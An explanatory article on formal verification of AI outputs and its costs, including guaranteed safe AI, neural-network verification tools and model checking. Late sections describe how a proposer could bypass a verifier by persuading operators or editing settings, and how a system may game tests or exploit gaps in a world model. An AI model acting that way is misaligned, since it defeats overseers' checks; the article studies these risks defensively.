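# Whether the cost of verifying AI outputs grows faster than AI capability

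## What verification of AI outputs involves and what it costs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine behaves as it should. Engineers have applied it for decades to small, critical software, such as compilers, operating-system kernels and the code on board a Mars lander. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed applying it to what AI systems produce. An AI system (the proposer) would suggest a plan, a piece of code or a controller, meaning a program or neural network that chooses actions step by step from what it observes. Nobody would act on the suggestion until a verifier had accepted it. The verifier is a procedure that accepts an output only with a proof that it meets its specification, a precise statement of acceptable behaviour.

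Whether such a scheme is usable depends on its cost. As proposers become more capable, their outputs become longer, more complex, more numerous and less familiar, and someone has to check them all. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the thesis of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Nora Ammann writes that AI agents now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it has not kept pace. Ammann's footnote gives a less extreme example, in which an AI system rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. Still, the volume is rising. Anthropic reports in a 2026 analysis of how people use its coding tool that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

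### Testing an output and proving a property of it

Ammann lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications. Suppose a waterworks has n tanks in a row, each with ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, and a valve that is open or shut. A feed delivers at most one unit of water per step into the first tank. An open valve lets one unit per step flow into the next tank, or into a drain at the end of the row, so each tank gains at most one unit per step. A controller written by an AI system reads the levels at the start of every step and sets the valves. It opens the valve of any tank at level 8 or higher. Below level 8, it may open or shut valves for other reasons, such as holding water back for the evening. No tank may ever overflow, that is, take in water that would raise it past level 9.

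An engineer tests this controller by running it in simulation. In each step the feed either delivers a unit or does not, so a run of 100 steps has 2^100 possible inflow sequences, about 10^30. A million runs without a failure are good evidence about those million sequences but weaker evidence about the rest.

A proof covers all of them at once. Suppose no tank starts above level 8. A tank at level 7 or lower gains at most one unit in the next step, so it ends at 8 or lower. A tank at level 8 has its valve open, so it loses one unit and gains at most one, and it also ends at 8 or lower. Therefore no tank ever rises above level 8, whatever the feed does and however many tanks there are. The condition "no tank is above level 8" is an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every step preserves it. The proof uses only the controller's rule of opening the valve at 8 and the limits on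 how much water enters and leaves a tank in one step. Having a machine check every combination of levels and valves instead would take far more work as n grows.

The gap between the two methods is wide for real AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. The paper grants that testing can support a numerical estimate of reliability. For example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. But that estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Testing is even less reliable against deliberate attackers, who may be better than the testers at finding bad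 inputs.

Testing can also miss errors in ordinary software. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Украина, describes a project in which Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs. Anthropic's model Claude turned the tests into specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, and the work exposed hundreds of errors. One of them, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, so it is easy to see why years of fuzzing would miss it. The report relies on Anthropic's own claims.

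Another reason to prefer proofs is that a system trained against tests can learn to pass them without doing what they were meant to measure. David Dalrymple, who ran the ARIA programme before Ammann, argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that this is much harder with a proof checker, because the system has to prove correctness for all cases.

### World model, specification and verifier

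The waterworks argument has the same parts as what Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI". The rules for how water moves are the world model, a mathematical description of how the output's actions change the environment. "No tank ever overflows" is the specification. The verifier confirms that the controller satisfies the specification in that model, and issues a certificate. A certificate is a proof, or an object such as an invariant, that lets a checker confirm a property without repeating the original search. Given the invariant "no tank above level 8", a checker only needs to confirm that it holds at the start and that no single step can break it.

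Dalrymple and colleagues set requirements for the specification, the verifier, and the world model. The specification should encode the risks that a society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, which may be a full proof, a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm, or, more weakly, an estimate that converges on the right value as computing time grows. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and where it cannot be exact, it should allow for too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

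The approach needs a world model because a specification without one can only relate inputs to outputs. Such a specification could require the controller to send the open signal when the reading is 8, but the town cares that no tank overflows, which depends on the controller, the pipes and the water together. The proposer can be a neural network that nobody understands, provided that its output passes the check. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the earlier edition of the ARIA thesis, calls the checking apparatus a gatekeeper. In its design, frontier models do much of the work inside the gatekeeper by helping to write the world model and search for the proof, and a separate, formally verified checker inspects the result.

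### What a guarantee relative to a model covers

Suppose a storm pushes two units per step through the feed. The first tank, at level 8 with its valve open, rises to 9 and then overflows. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the feed delivers at most one unit per step, which was false during the storm.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for how far model error weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and the controller provably meets its specification in the model over T steps, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. If the waterworks takes one step per minute and ε is one in ten thousand, this bound is about 87% over a day (T = 1,440) and about 36% over a week. The actual probability may be higher, since many model errors would do no harm, but a guarantee of only 36% is no use to a waterworks.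 Dalrymple and colleagues propose approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before the next period, which also makes each proof easier. They add a monitor that compares incoming data with the model and hands control to a simple backup when the two disagree. At the waterworks, the monitor could use a flow gauge and the backup could be a device that closes the feed.

Critics see a more basic problem, that a formal proof about software or a world model may not hold in the real world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Mars lander Perseverance. Engineers verified that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software faults. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*,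 Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the framework's world model matches the world closely enough, and would rather spend that time working out the threats directly.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, concedes that every guarantee concerns a model but argues that the model only has to be sound, not exact. A sound model allows everything that can happen in reality. For example, a narrow enough feed pipe can make "at most one unit per step" true without any prediction of rainfall, and the proof needs only that the bound is true.

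That reply works for the waterworks, because a pipe's width sets a physical limit. It works badly where the environment consists of particular people, and the same author concedes that safe chatbots and other problems that depend on what individual humans do are a poor fit. Power grids and supply chains are better candidates. It is still disputed how many valuable tasks have bounds as firm as the pipe's, and whether anyone can write those bounds down in time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* fairly points out that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions can still be hard to check, though. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is similarly cautious. It says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and that current methods cannot yet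 support strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems.

The assumptions are part of what specialists call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof's guarantee to hold. It includes the world model, the specification, the hardware and the program that checks the proof. People write machine-checked proofs in software called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The checker is the least worrying part of the trusted base because it can be very small; Dalrymple and colleagues put it at a few hundred lines of code.

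It is harder to verify that the parts of a system match each other than to verify each part. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves cryptographically which language model produced a given reply. The system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, but its developers do not promise that the three agree, and somebody has to read the Lean statements by hand to find out. Dickson raises a similar concern about hardware, since a buyer cannot easily tell whether a physical machine is the one described in the proof. The framework's proponents respond with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help, but the buyer would have to trust those too.

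### Who pays for what

The cost of verification comes from writing the model and specification, finding the proof, checking the proof, and redoing this work after changes. AI progress affects each of these costs differently, and different people bear them.

The people who know the plant and those responsible for it must write the model and specification. At the waterworks, somebody must establish that a valve opens within one step and that the feed cannot deliver two units. Dalrymple's thesis requires teams of humans to audit these models, since all later steps depend on them, and ARIA funds separate work on how the people affected should decide what risk is acceptable. In an open-ended setting, modelling and specification may account for most of the cost of verification. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving but sees little evidence of similar help with modelling and specification.

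The developer who wants the output accepted has to find the proof. This has traditionally been slow, skilled work. The proof that the CompCert compiler is correct took about 3 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). AI provers are now replacing much of this labour cost with computing costs.

Checking falls to whoever relies on the result, such as an operator, a regulator or a customer. It is usually the part that takes the least work, because confirming a proof is much easier than discovering one. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups behind Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof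 about a day later, using several independent checkers. They also certified the statement, which is a separate task because a checker can confirm that all 17 million lines are correct without showing that they prove the theorem people had in mind.

Whoever owns the system must redo the verification as the system changes over its life, and even a small change can make this necessary. Suppose the town fits slower valves, which respond one step late. A tank that reaches level 8 with its valve shut can now rise to 9 before the valve opens. It still never overflows, because water then runs out as fast as it comes in. The unchanged controller is still safe, but the old invariant is now false. Someone has to find a new one: no tank ever passes level 9, and any tank at level 9 has its valve open.

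A rough formula keeps the parts apart. Let M be the cost of the model and specification, f the cost of finding one proof, c the cost of checking it, and r the cost of redoing the work after one change. For k outputs and u changes under the same model, the total is

M + k(f + c) + ur

and the cost per output is M/k + f + c + ur/k. If many outputs share one model, M almost vanishes from the cost of each. Dalrymple and colleagues count this as a main advantage over test suites, which a developer has to run afresh for every new system. The advantage shrinks when outputs become unfamiliar as well as numerous, because each new kind of plant or task brings an M of its own.

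### Three ways to read the question

Whether verification cost grows faster than capability depends on which cost is measured. The cost per output may rise as outputs become more complex, and the total cost may rise as they become more numerous. Cost may also rise or fall relative to the verification budget, which itself grows because capable AI systems can do the proving. The figures below are invented and cover three successive generations of a proposer that writes controllers.

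| Generation | Lines per controller | Controllers per month | Proving hours per controller | Proving hours per month | Proving hours available | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 400 | 500 | 80% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 90,000 | 200,000 | 45% |

Verification per output keeps up comfortably, since controllers become four times as long while proving each one takes a little over twice as many hours. But the total proving hours become 225 times as large, and a utility limited to 500 hours a month could verify only five of the thousand controllers in the last row. If AI provers enlarge the budget twentyfold per generation, the share of it needed for verification falls by nearly half.

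All three readings appear in the ARIA documents. Ammann's remark that proof effort "has historically scaled poorly with system size" concerns the cost per output, while the complaint that AI writes software faster than people can verify it concerns the total. The programme's change of course relied on the budget growing. ARIA cancelled its plan to fund specialised AI provers and moved £18 million into tools because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. This was a forecast by the people running the programme, and the actual gain would have to be measured.

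The budget in the table also treats all hours as alike. Suppose every controller comes with its own specification, which takes a person one hour to read. That makes 10 hours of reading a month in the first generation, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. Two reviewers with 300 hours between them can keep up through the second generation, but in the third they can read only 300 of the 1,000 specifications, while more than half of the proving budget goes unused. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit with care. When Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove the encryption code in the messaging app Signal, the agents flagged about one percent of the codebase for people to review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's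 encryption protocol*. One percent is little for a single library, but if the fraction stays fixed, the reading grows as fast as the code does.

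## Deciding what to verify: the AI model or what it produces

The waterworks proof covered only the controller, not the AI system that wrote it. An engineer could instead try to verify the AI system itself, so that everything it wrote would be safe. In an intermediate case, the AI system might deliver its controller as a small neural network instead of readable code. The engineer would then have to verify a neural network, but one far smaller than the AI system.

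Verifying the proposer is attractive because the engineer would need only one proof per version. In the formula M + k(f + c) + ur, k would drop from the number of outputs to 1, however much the system produced, although each retraining would need a new proof. A small neural controller offers a milder form of this advantage, since one proof covers every decision it makes until someone changes it.

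Checking a single plan covers the least. Suppose the proposer suggests keeping the first tank's valve shut for six steps, starting from level 3. The feed adds at most one unit per step, so the tank ends at 9 or lower and the plan passes. A seven-step version fails because a steady inflow would overflow the tank. The check takes one line of arithmetic, but the operator has to repeat it for every new plan.

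### What a proof about a neural network covers

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks this function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training sets the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters.

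The usual theorem about such a network is that its output stays within some bounds for every input in some region. For an image classifier, the region might be all images that differ from a given photo by at most 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. The bound is that the correct label has the highest score for all of these images.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved theorems of this kind about prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes the position and speed of a nearby aircraft and advises whether to hold course or turn. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, a lot for certified avionics, and found that 45 small networks with 300 ReLU neurons each could replace it in less than 3 MB. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of these networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain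 situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also found an input on which one network contradicted the table, a fault the developers planned to fix by retraining. One proof about a single network took 50 hours, and five other attempts ran out of time.

Each ReLU neuron is inactive when its input is negative and active when its input is positive. Once we know which neurons are active, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can check it quickly. But 300 neurons have 2^300 possible combinations of active and inactive, about 2 × 10^90. Most of these combinations turn out not to matter, and Katz and colleagues often found that fixing the states of about 10% of the neurons determined all the others.

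They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all ReLU networks would also be a fast method for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof starts from one of these, called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three yes/no variables (or their negations), and the question is whether some assignment makes at least one entry in every clause true. Writing yes as 1 and no as 0, a neuron can evaluate a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3 by computing

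y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

This gives 0 if all three entries are 0, and 1 otherwise. A network that adds up these values for n clauses can output n only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. So anyone who can always tell whether a network can produce a given output can also solve 3-SAT. Katz and colleagues use a few extra neurons to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks may be much easier to verify. But it suggests that confirming a violation is easier than confirming that there are none. Anyone can confirm that a network violates its specification by running it once on an input that causes the violation. If no such input exists, there may be no short proof of that, and people have to trust the verification tool or check a long proof.

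### Bounding and branching by hand

Current tools combine two techniques. Bound propagation computes limits on every neuron, layer by layer, and branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. A network with two neurons is enough to show both. Suppose it sets the speed y of a pump at the waterworks from a pressure reading x, which the engineer has rescaled to lie between −1 and 2:

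a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(x − 1)
y = a − 2b

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.2.

The simplest form of bound propagation uses intervals. Since x is at most 2, a lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −2 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1. The largest y that these intervals allow is 2 − 0 = 2. But y can never reach 2, because a equals 2 only when x is 2, and then b is 1. The bound is too high because the method treats a and b as if they were independent.

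Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by bounding each neuron with a straight line in x. Between −1 and 2, the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the line that joins its end points, so a ≤ (2/3)(x + 1). Because b enters with a minus sign, it needs a lower bound. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z), and choosing α = 1/3 gives b ≥ (x − 1)/3. Together,

y ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) − (2/3)(x − 1) = 4/3

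This is better than 2 but still above 1.2, and no other slope for b improves it.

So the tool splits the problem into the two cases of neuron a. If x ≤ 0, both a and b are 0, so y = 0. If x ≥ 0, then a = x, and x − 1 lies between −1 and 1. The lower bound with slope 1/2 gives b ≥ (x − 1)/2, so y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. In both cases y stays below 1.2, which completes the proof. The two neurons have four combinations of cases, but the proof needed only one split.

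If a branch had stayed above 1.2, the tool would have split again. Each additional split can double the number of branches, which is why the running time is exponential in the worst case. The running time therefore depends heavily on how many neurons the bounds leave undecided, and that number grows with the size of the input region. Katz and colleagues measured this effect with their method, which also splits neurons. For one ACAS Xu input, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any of the five input values alters the advice. For changes of up to 0.1, it took about four hours.

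### What the competition results show about size

Researchers have compared verification tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Each benchmark consists of networks, properties and time limits. A tool solves a case by proving the property or finding an input that violates it.

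The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, runs the techniques of the pump example on graphics processors. The α stands for slopes that it adjusts to tighten the bounds, and the β for how it includes the splits when computing them. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for a violation and then tries bound propagation without branching, solved 1,551. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases within 116 seconds each, including the five that Katz and colleagues could not finish in 2017. Faster hardware accounts for some of that improvement.

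| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per case | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence get the right label | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice is appropriate in a range of encounters | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | Grid limits roughly hold when demand varies | 10 min on average | 68 of 69 |
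| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Pixel changes do not alter the label | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

The table suggests that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tools solved every problem for VGG-16, the largest network, but some of those problems change only a single pixel. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, gives more direct evidence. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons whose case stays open, which makes the same property harder to prove.

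Konstantin Kaulen ran 60,000 checks on image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. Widening one network raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of checks that ran out of time rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. For networks that had to withstand larger pixel changes, widening made almost no difference to the timeouts. On 60 cases that Kaulen chose to cover the whole range of difficulty, the best tool solved 38. Sixty cases is a small sample, and accuracy on tiny images is a narrow measure of capability, but in one setting at least, timeouts rose much faster than accuracy.

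The tools also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Most of the methods also reason about exact numbers, while a real network rounds its calculations, so an input very near the boundary can pass in the proof but fail when the network runs. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate checker can confirm. AI may make verification tools easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, and it came second with 3,108 solved cases and no recorded wrong answers.

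These methods are still far from being able to verify large language models. Such models are transformers, a design in which every part of the input can affect how the network treats every other part, which makes tight bounds harder to compute. The α,β-CROWN team cut the competition's image transformers down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and these networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and 2.3 million times as many as those transformers. Developers often do not publish the sizes of their newest models.

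The closest attempt on a language model uses GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether small changes to the model's input can alter the next word fragment (token) it predicts. Calculating the sensitivity of all 50,257 possible tokens required too much computing power, so the researchers used an approximation and multiplied the error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, they found no wrong certificates (guarantees that the predicted token will not change) in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. But they chose that factor by experiment, so the result is strong evidence, not proof. Each certificate also covers only one token, while a chatbot's answer may run to thousands.

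### Why "does not deceive" is hard to state

Even with a verifier fast enough for a frontier model, people would still need a theorem to prove. The theorem is easy to write down for an image classifier because the input region is a box of pixel values and the output is a label. But there is no agreed way to state "the model does not deceive its users" as a theorem.

Deception is hard to define mathematically. If it means making false statements, the specification needs a mathematical account of what is true on every subject a user might raise. That definition also counts honest mistakes as deception and misses replies that mislead with carefully chosen true statements. A better definition is that the model deceives when it asserts something it believes to be false, but applying it requires a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs from billions of numbers, which Dalrymple and colleagues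 call difficult for black-box models. If the definition also requires an intent to mislead, intent must be defined too. "Harm" raises similar difficulties, because whether advice is harmful can depend on facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases.

The input region is also hard to define for language models. For images, an engineer can list the pixel changes that should not matter, but nobody can specify all the ways of asking the same question. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 4 × 10^37 eight-token inputs, and inputs that are close in the network's internal numbers may not be close in meaning.

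The competition's safeNLP benchmark shows what people can prove about language today. Its designers wanted assurance that a chatbot will admit to being a machine when asked, as EU law requires. They took questions asking whether a chatbot is a machine, along with a set of medical queries, generated rewordings of each sentence, and used a language model to convert them into points in a 30-dimensional space. They then drew the smallest box around each group of points. The tools must prove or disprove that a small classifier labels every point in a box correctly. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases. The property was false in 662 of them, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist such variations.

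That is useful to know about the classifier, which could serve as a filter in front of a larger system. But the proof does not cover the chatbot's reply, and a user could word the question in a way that falls outside the box. When a definition is missing, the usual solution is to verify a stand-in property like this one. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in that tracks the real goal in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it.

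Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, and their work might one day lead to a usable definition of a model's beliefs. Until then, faster verifiers alone will not guarantee that a model is honest.

### Checking the output

It is often easier to specify what an output must do than what a model must do. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires that both programs behave the same on all permitted inputs and that the new one is free of certain security flaws. The proof concerns only the two programs, so it would take the same work whether the model that wrote the translation had a billion parameters or a trillion, and a human programmer's translation would need the same proof.

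The main reason to verify outputs rather than the AI model is that the work required depends on the output, the specification and the world model, not on the AI model's parameter count. Capability still affects the amount of work through the length and number of the outputs. But a longer program is much easier to verify than a network a thousand times larger with no agreed specification.

A small neural controller falls between these cases because it is an output of the design process but also a model small enough for existing tools to verify. However, proving bounds on the network alone does not establish much about how the physical system it controls will behave. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice that ACAS Xu gives, but left for later the question of whether aircraft that follow it avoid each other. One VNN-COMP benchmark addresses this kind of question by combining the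 system's motion, the controller and a neural certificate (a network that marks out the safe states) into a single network. The best tools settled all 12 of its cases, though these systems have only two to six state variables.

Verifying the whole system can also work when nobody can specify some of its parts. No formula defines whether a patch of pixels shows a pedestrian, so nobody can formally prove that a car's camera software recognises pedestrians correctly. But a formula can require the car to keep its distance from every object in the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite work that verifies self-driving systems in this way. The difficulty is then in the world model, which must allow for the camera's errors.

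One gap in checking outputs is that the verifier examines only what somebody submits to it. If the proposer at the waterworks can also message the operators or log in to the control computer, it could persuade an operator to override a valve, or change a setting directly, and the proof about the controller would remain correct. Verifying the proposer itself would in principle cover this behaviour. Anyone who verifies only the outputs needs a separate barrier to ensure that the proposer can act on the plant only through the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues leave the choice of barrier open, and the formula M + k(f + c) + ur does not include its cost.

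The other gap is in the world model, which for the waterworks describes only water levels. A controller that slams the valves open and shut at every step could satisfy "no tank ever overflows" and still burst the pipes with pressure surges. A careless designer might build such a controller by accident, and the engineers would add pressure to the model after the first burst pipe. A capable proposer is harder to handle because many controllers will pass the check and the proposer chooses which to submit. If its training rewards something the model leaves out, such as low pumping costs, it will tend to find controllers that save money by straining the pipes. The error rate ε in the bound (1 − ε)^T therefore depends partly on who picks the actions, and an estimate from the plant's years under human operators may be too low.

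## Working out how hard the check can get

Suppose the waterworks engineer wants to verify the controller and has written down the rules for how water moves. The most direct check, called model checking, is to have a computer visit every state the plant can reach and look for an overflow. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis explain in *Model Checking* that the tool either confirms the property or, in most cases, returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps leading to a violation. Nobody has to think of a proof, but the number of states can be enormous.

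### Counting the states

A tank has ten levels and its valve has two positions, so one tank has 20 states. Each additional tank multiplies the total by 20, because each of its states can occur with any combination of the other tanks' states.

| Tanks | States | Time at a billion states per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 billionths of a second |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8 millionths of a second |
| 10 | about 10^13 | about 3 hours |
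| 20 | about 10^26 | about 3 billion years |

Specialists call this growth "state explosion." If computing power doubled every year, exhaustive checking could cover one more tank about every four years. Leaving out the states that the controller avoids hardly helps. Its rule keeps each tank at level 8 or lower, with the valve open at 8, which leaves 17 of the 20 states per tank. Twenty tanks would still have about 4 × 10^24 states.

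Software has the same problem, because each bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. A controller that uses one kilobyte of memory has up to 2^8192 states, a number with 2,467 digits. This kind of check therefore gets exponentially harder as a proposer writes longer programs that use more memory.

### What the worst-case theorems rule out

Several theorems limit what any algorithm can do about this, and each holds under its own conditions. The strongest is the undecidability of the halting problem. It applies to programs with unlimited memory, and it means that no algorithm can always tell whether such a program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of H's answer, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

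Checking a controller can run into the same difficulty. Suppose a controller opens every valve at level 8 as it should, but also runs an unrelated program, one instruction per step. If that program ever stops, the controller shuts all the valves for good, and a steady inflow makes the first tank overflow. The controller is safe exactly when the program never stops. A verifier that was right about every possible controller would therefore solve the halting problem.

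Rice's theorem (1953) generalises this to every property that depends only on what a program computes. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

Real controllers have finite memory, so in principle a computer could examine all their states. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) concede this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, but suggest that a check should need at most about 2^80 steps. Twenty tanks have almost 90 times that many states.

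The difficulty of checking a finite system depends on how one measures the size of the problem. Engineers often write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Clarke and colleagues report that the time to check an LTL formula grows linearly with the number of states and transitions in the model, but exponentially with the length of the formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

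The exponential factor is often harmless because formulas are short. "Always, no tank overflows" stays short however many tanks there are. A tool can also check a list of separate requirements one at a time. The factor matters more when a requirement holds only under many assumptions. For example, a requirement might assume that the operators eventually answer each of twenty different alarms. The tool may then have to track which alarms are still waiting for an answer, which can multiply the work by up to 2^20, or about a million.

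Checking time is linear in the size of the model, but the model here is the full graph of states, which can grow exponentially with the number of parts. Engineers describe a plant by its parts, so describing twenty tanks takes only a few more lines than describing three. When the input is that short description, checking even "no tank ever overflows" is PSPACE-complete in general.

Continuous quantities make the check harder. Real water levels vary continuously, and a model that combines continuous change with sudden switches is called a hybrid system. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it can reach a bad state, even when every quantity changes at a constant rate between switches. Roughly, this is because an exact real number can store unlimited information. A level of 1/2^c can represent the count c, and halving or doubling the level adds or subtracts one, so a few such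 levels can imitate a computer with unlimited memory. The problem is decidable for some narrower classes, including timed automata, whose only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same speed. Rounding the levels, as in the ten-level tank, also makes the problem finite, but it makes the model less detailed.

### Avoiding a visit to every state

In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a tool could handle whole sets of states at once. He used binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which describe a set as a flow chart of yes/no questions about bits and merge identical parts of the chart. For example, one set contains the states in which no tank is above level 8, with each level stored in four bits. If the first bit is 0, the level is at most 7 and the chart moves on to the next tank. If it is 1, the other three bits must all be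 0. The chart needs four questions per tank, or 80 for twenty tanks, to describe a set of about 10^25 states.

The tool starts from the diagram of the initial states and repeatedly adds all states reachable in one more step until no new ones appear. Burch, Clarke, McMillan and two co-authors published the method in 1992 in *Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond*. According to Clarke and colleagues, later refinements handled examples with more than 10^120 states, whereas tools that list states one by one were adequate for about a million. These numbers do not apply to arbitrary designs, because the method relies on regularities in circuits and protocols.

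The size of a BDD can also depend heavily on the order of the questions. Suppose a controller checks whether two 20-bit readings are equal. If the questions cover the bits in pairs, one from each reading, the chart needs about 60 questions. If they cover all of the first reading before the second, the chart needs a separate branch for every possible first reading, which takes more than a million questions. Finding a good order is difficult, and sometimes none exists. For the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers, the BDD grows exponentially with n in every order. A controller that multiplies a flow reading by a pressure reading could therefore be too hard for the method to check, even if it is only a few lines long.

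Bounded model checking takes a different approach and looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps k. The tool writes one large logical formula, which can be true only if there are states s0 to sk such that

- s0 is an initial state,
- each state follows from the one before it under the rules of the model, and
- at least one of the states violates the specification.

It passes this formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for yes/no values that make a formula true. Twenty tanks need 100 bits per state, so a check of 100 steps has about 10,000 variables, plus some auxiliary ones. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but Clarke and colleagues call solvers' progress on practical problems phenomenal. In one example they cite, a circuit with 9,510 memory cells produced a formula with 4 million variables, and the solver found the shortest error, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds.

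If the solver finds no violation, it has ruled out failures only within the first k steps. Suppose a controller fails only when all twenty tanks are at level 8. The feed delivers one unit at a time, so filling the tanks to that level from empty takes at least 160 steps, and a check of 100 steps would miss the failure. The result would cover all time if k were at least the system's diameter, which is the most steps the system could need to get from one state to another it can reach, taking the shortest route. But the diameter is hard to compute.

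This limit does not matter for some outputs. A six-step plan needs only a six-step check. Approving a controller for one week, at one step per minute, requires checking 10,080 steps, with about a million variables for twenty tanks. That is fewer variables than in the circuit example, although their number alone does not determine how long a solver takes.

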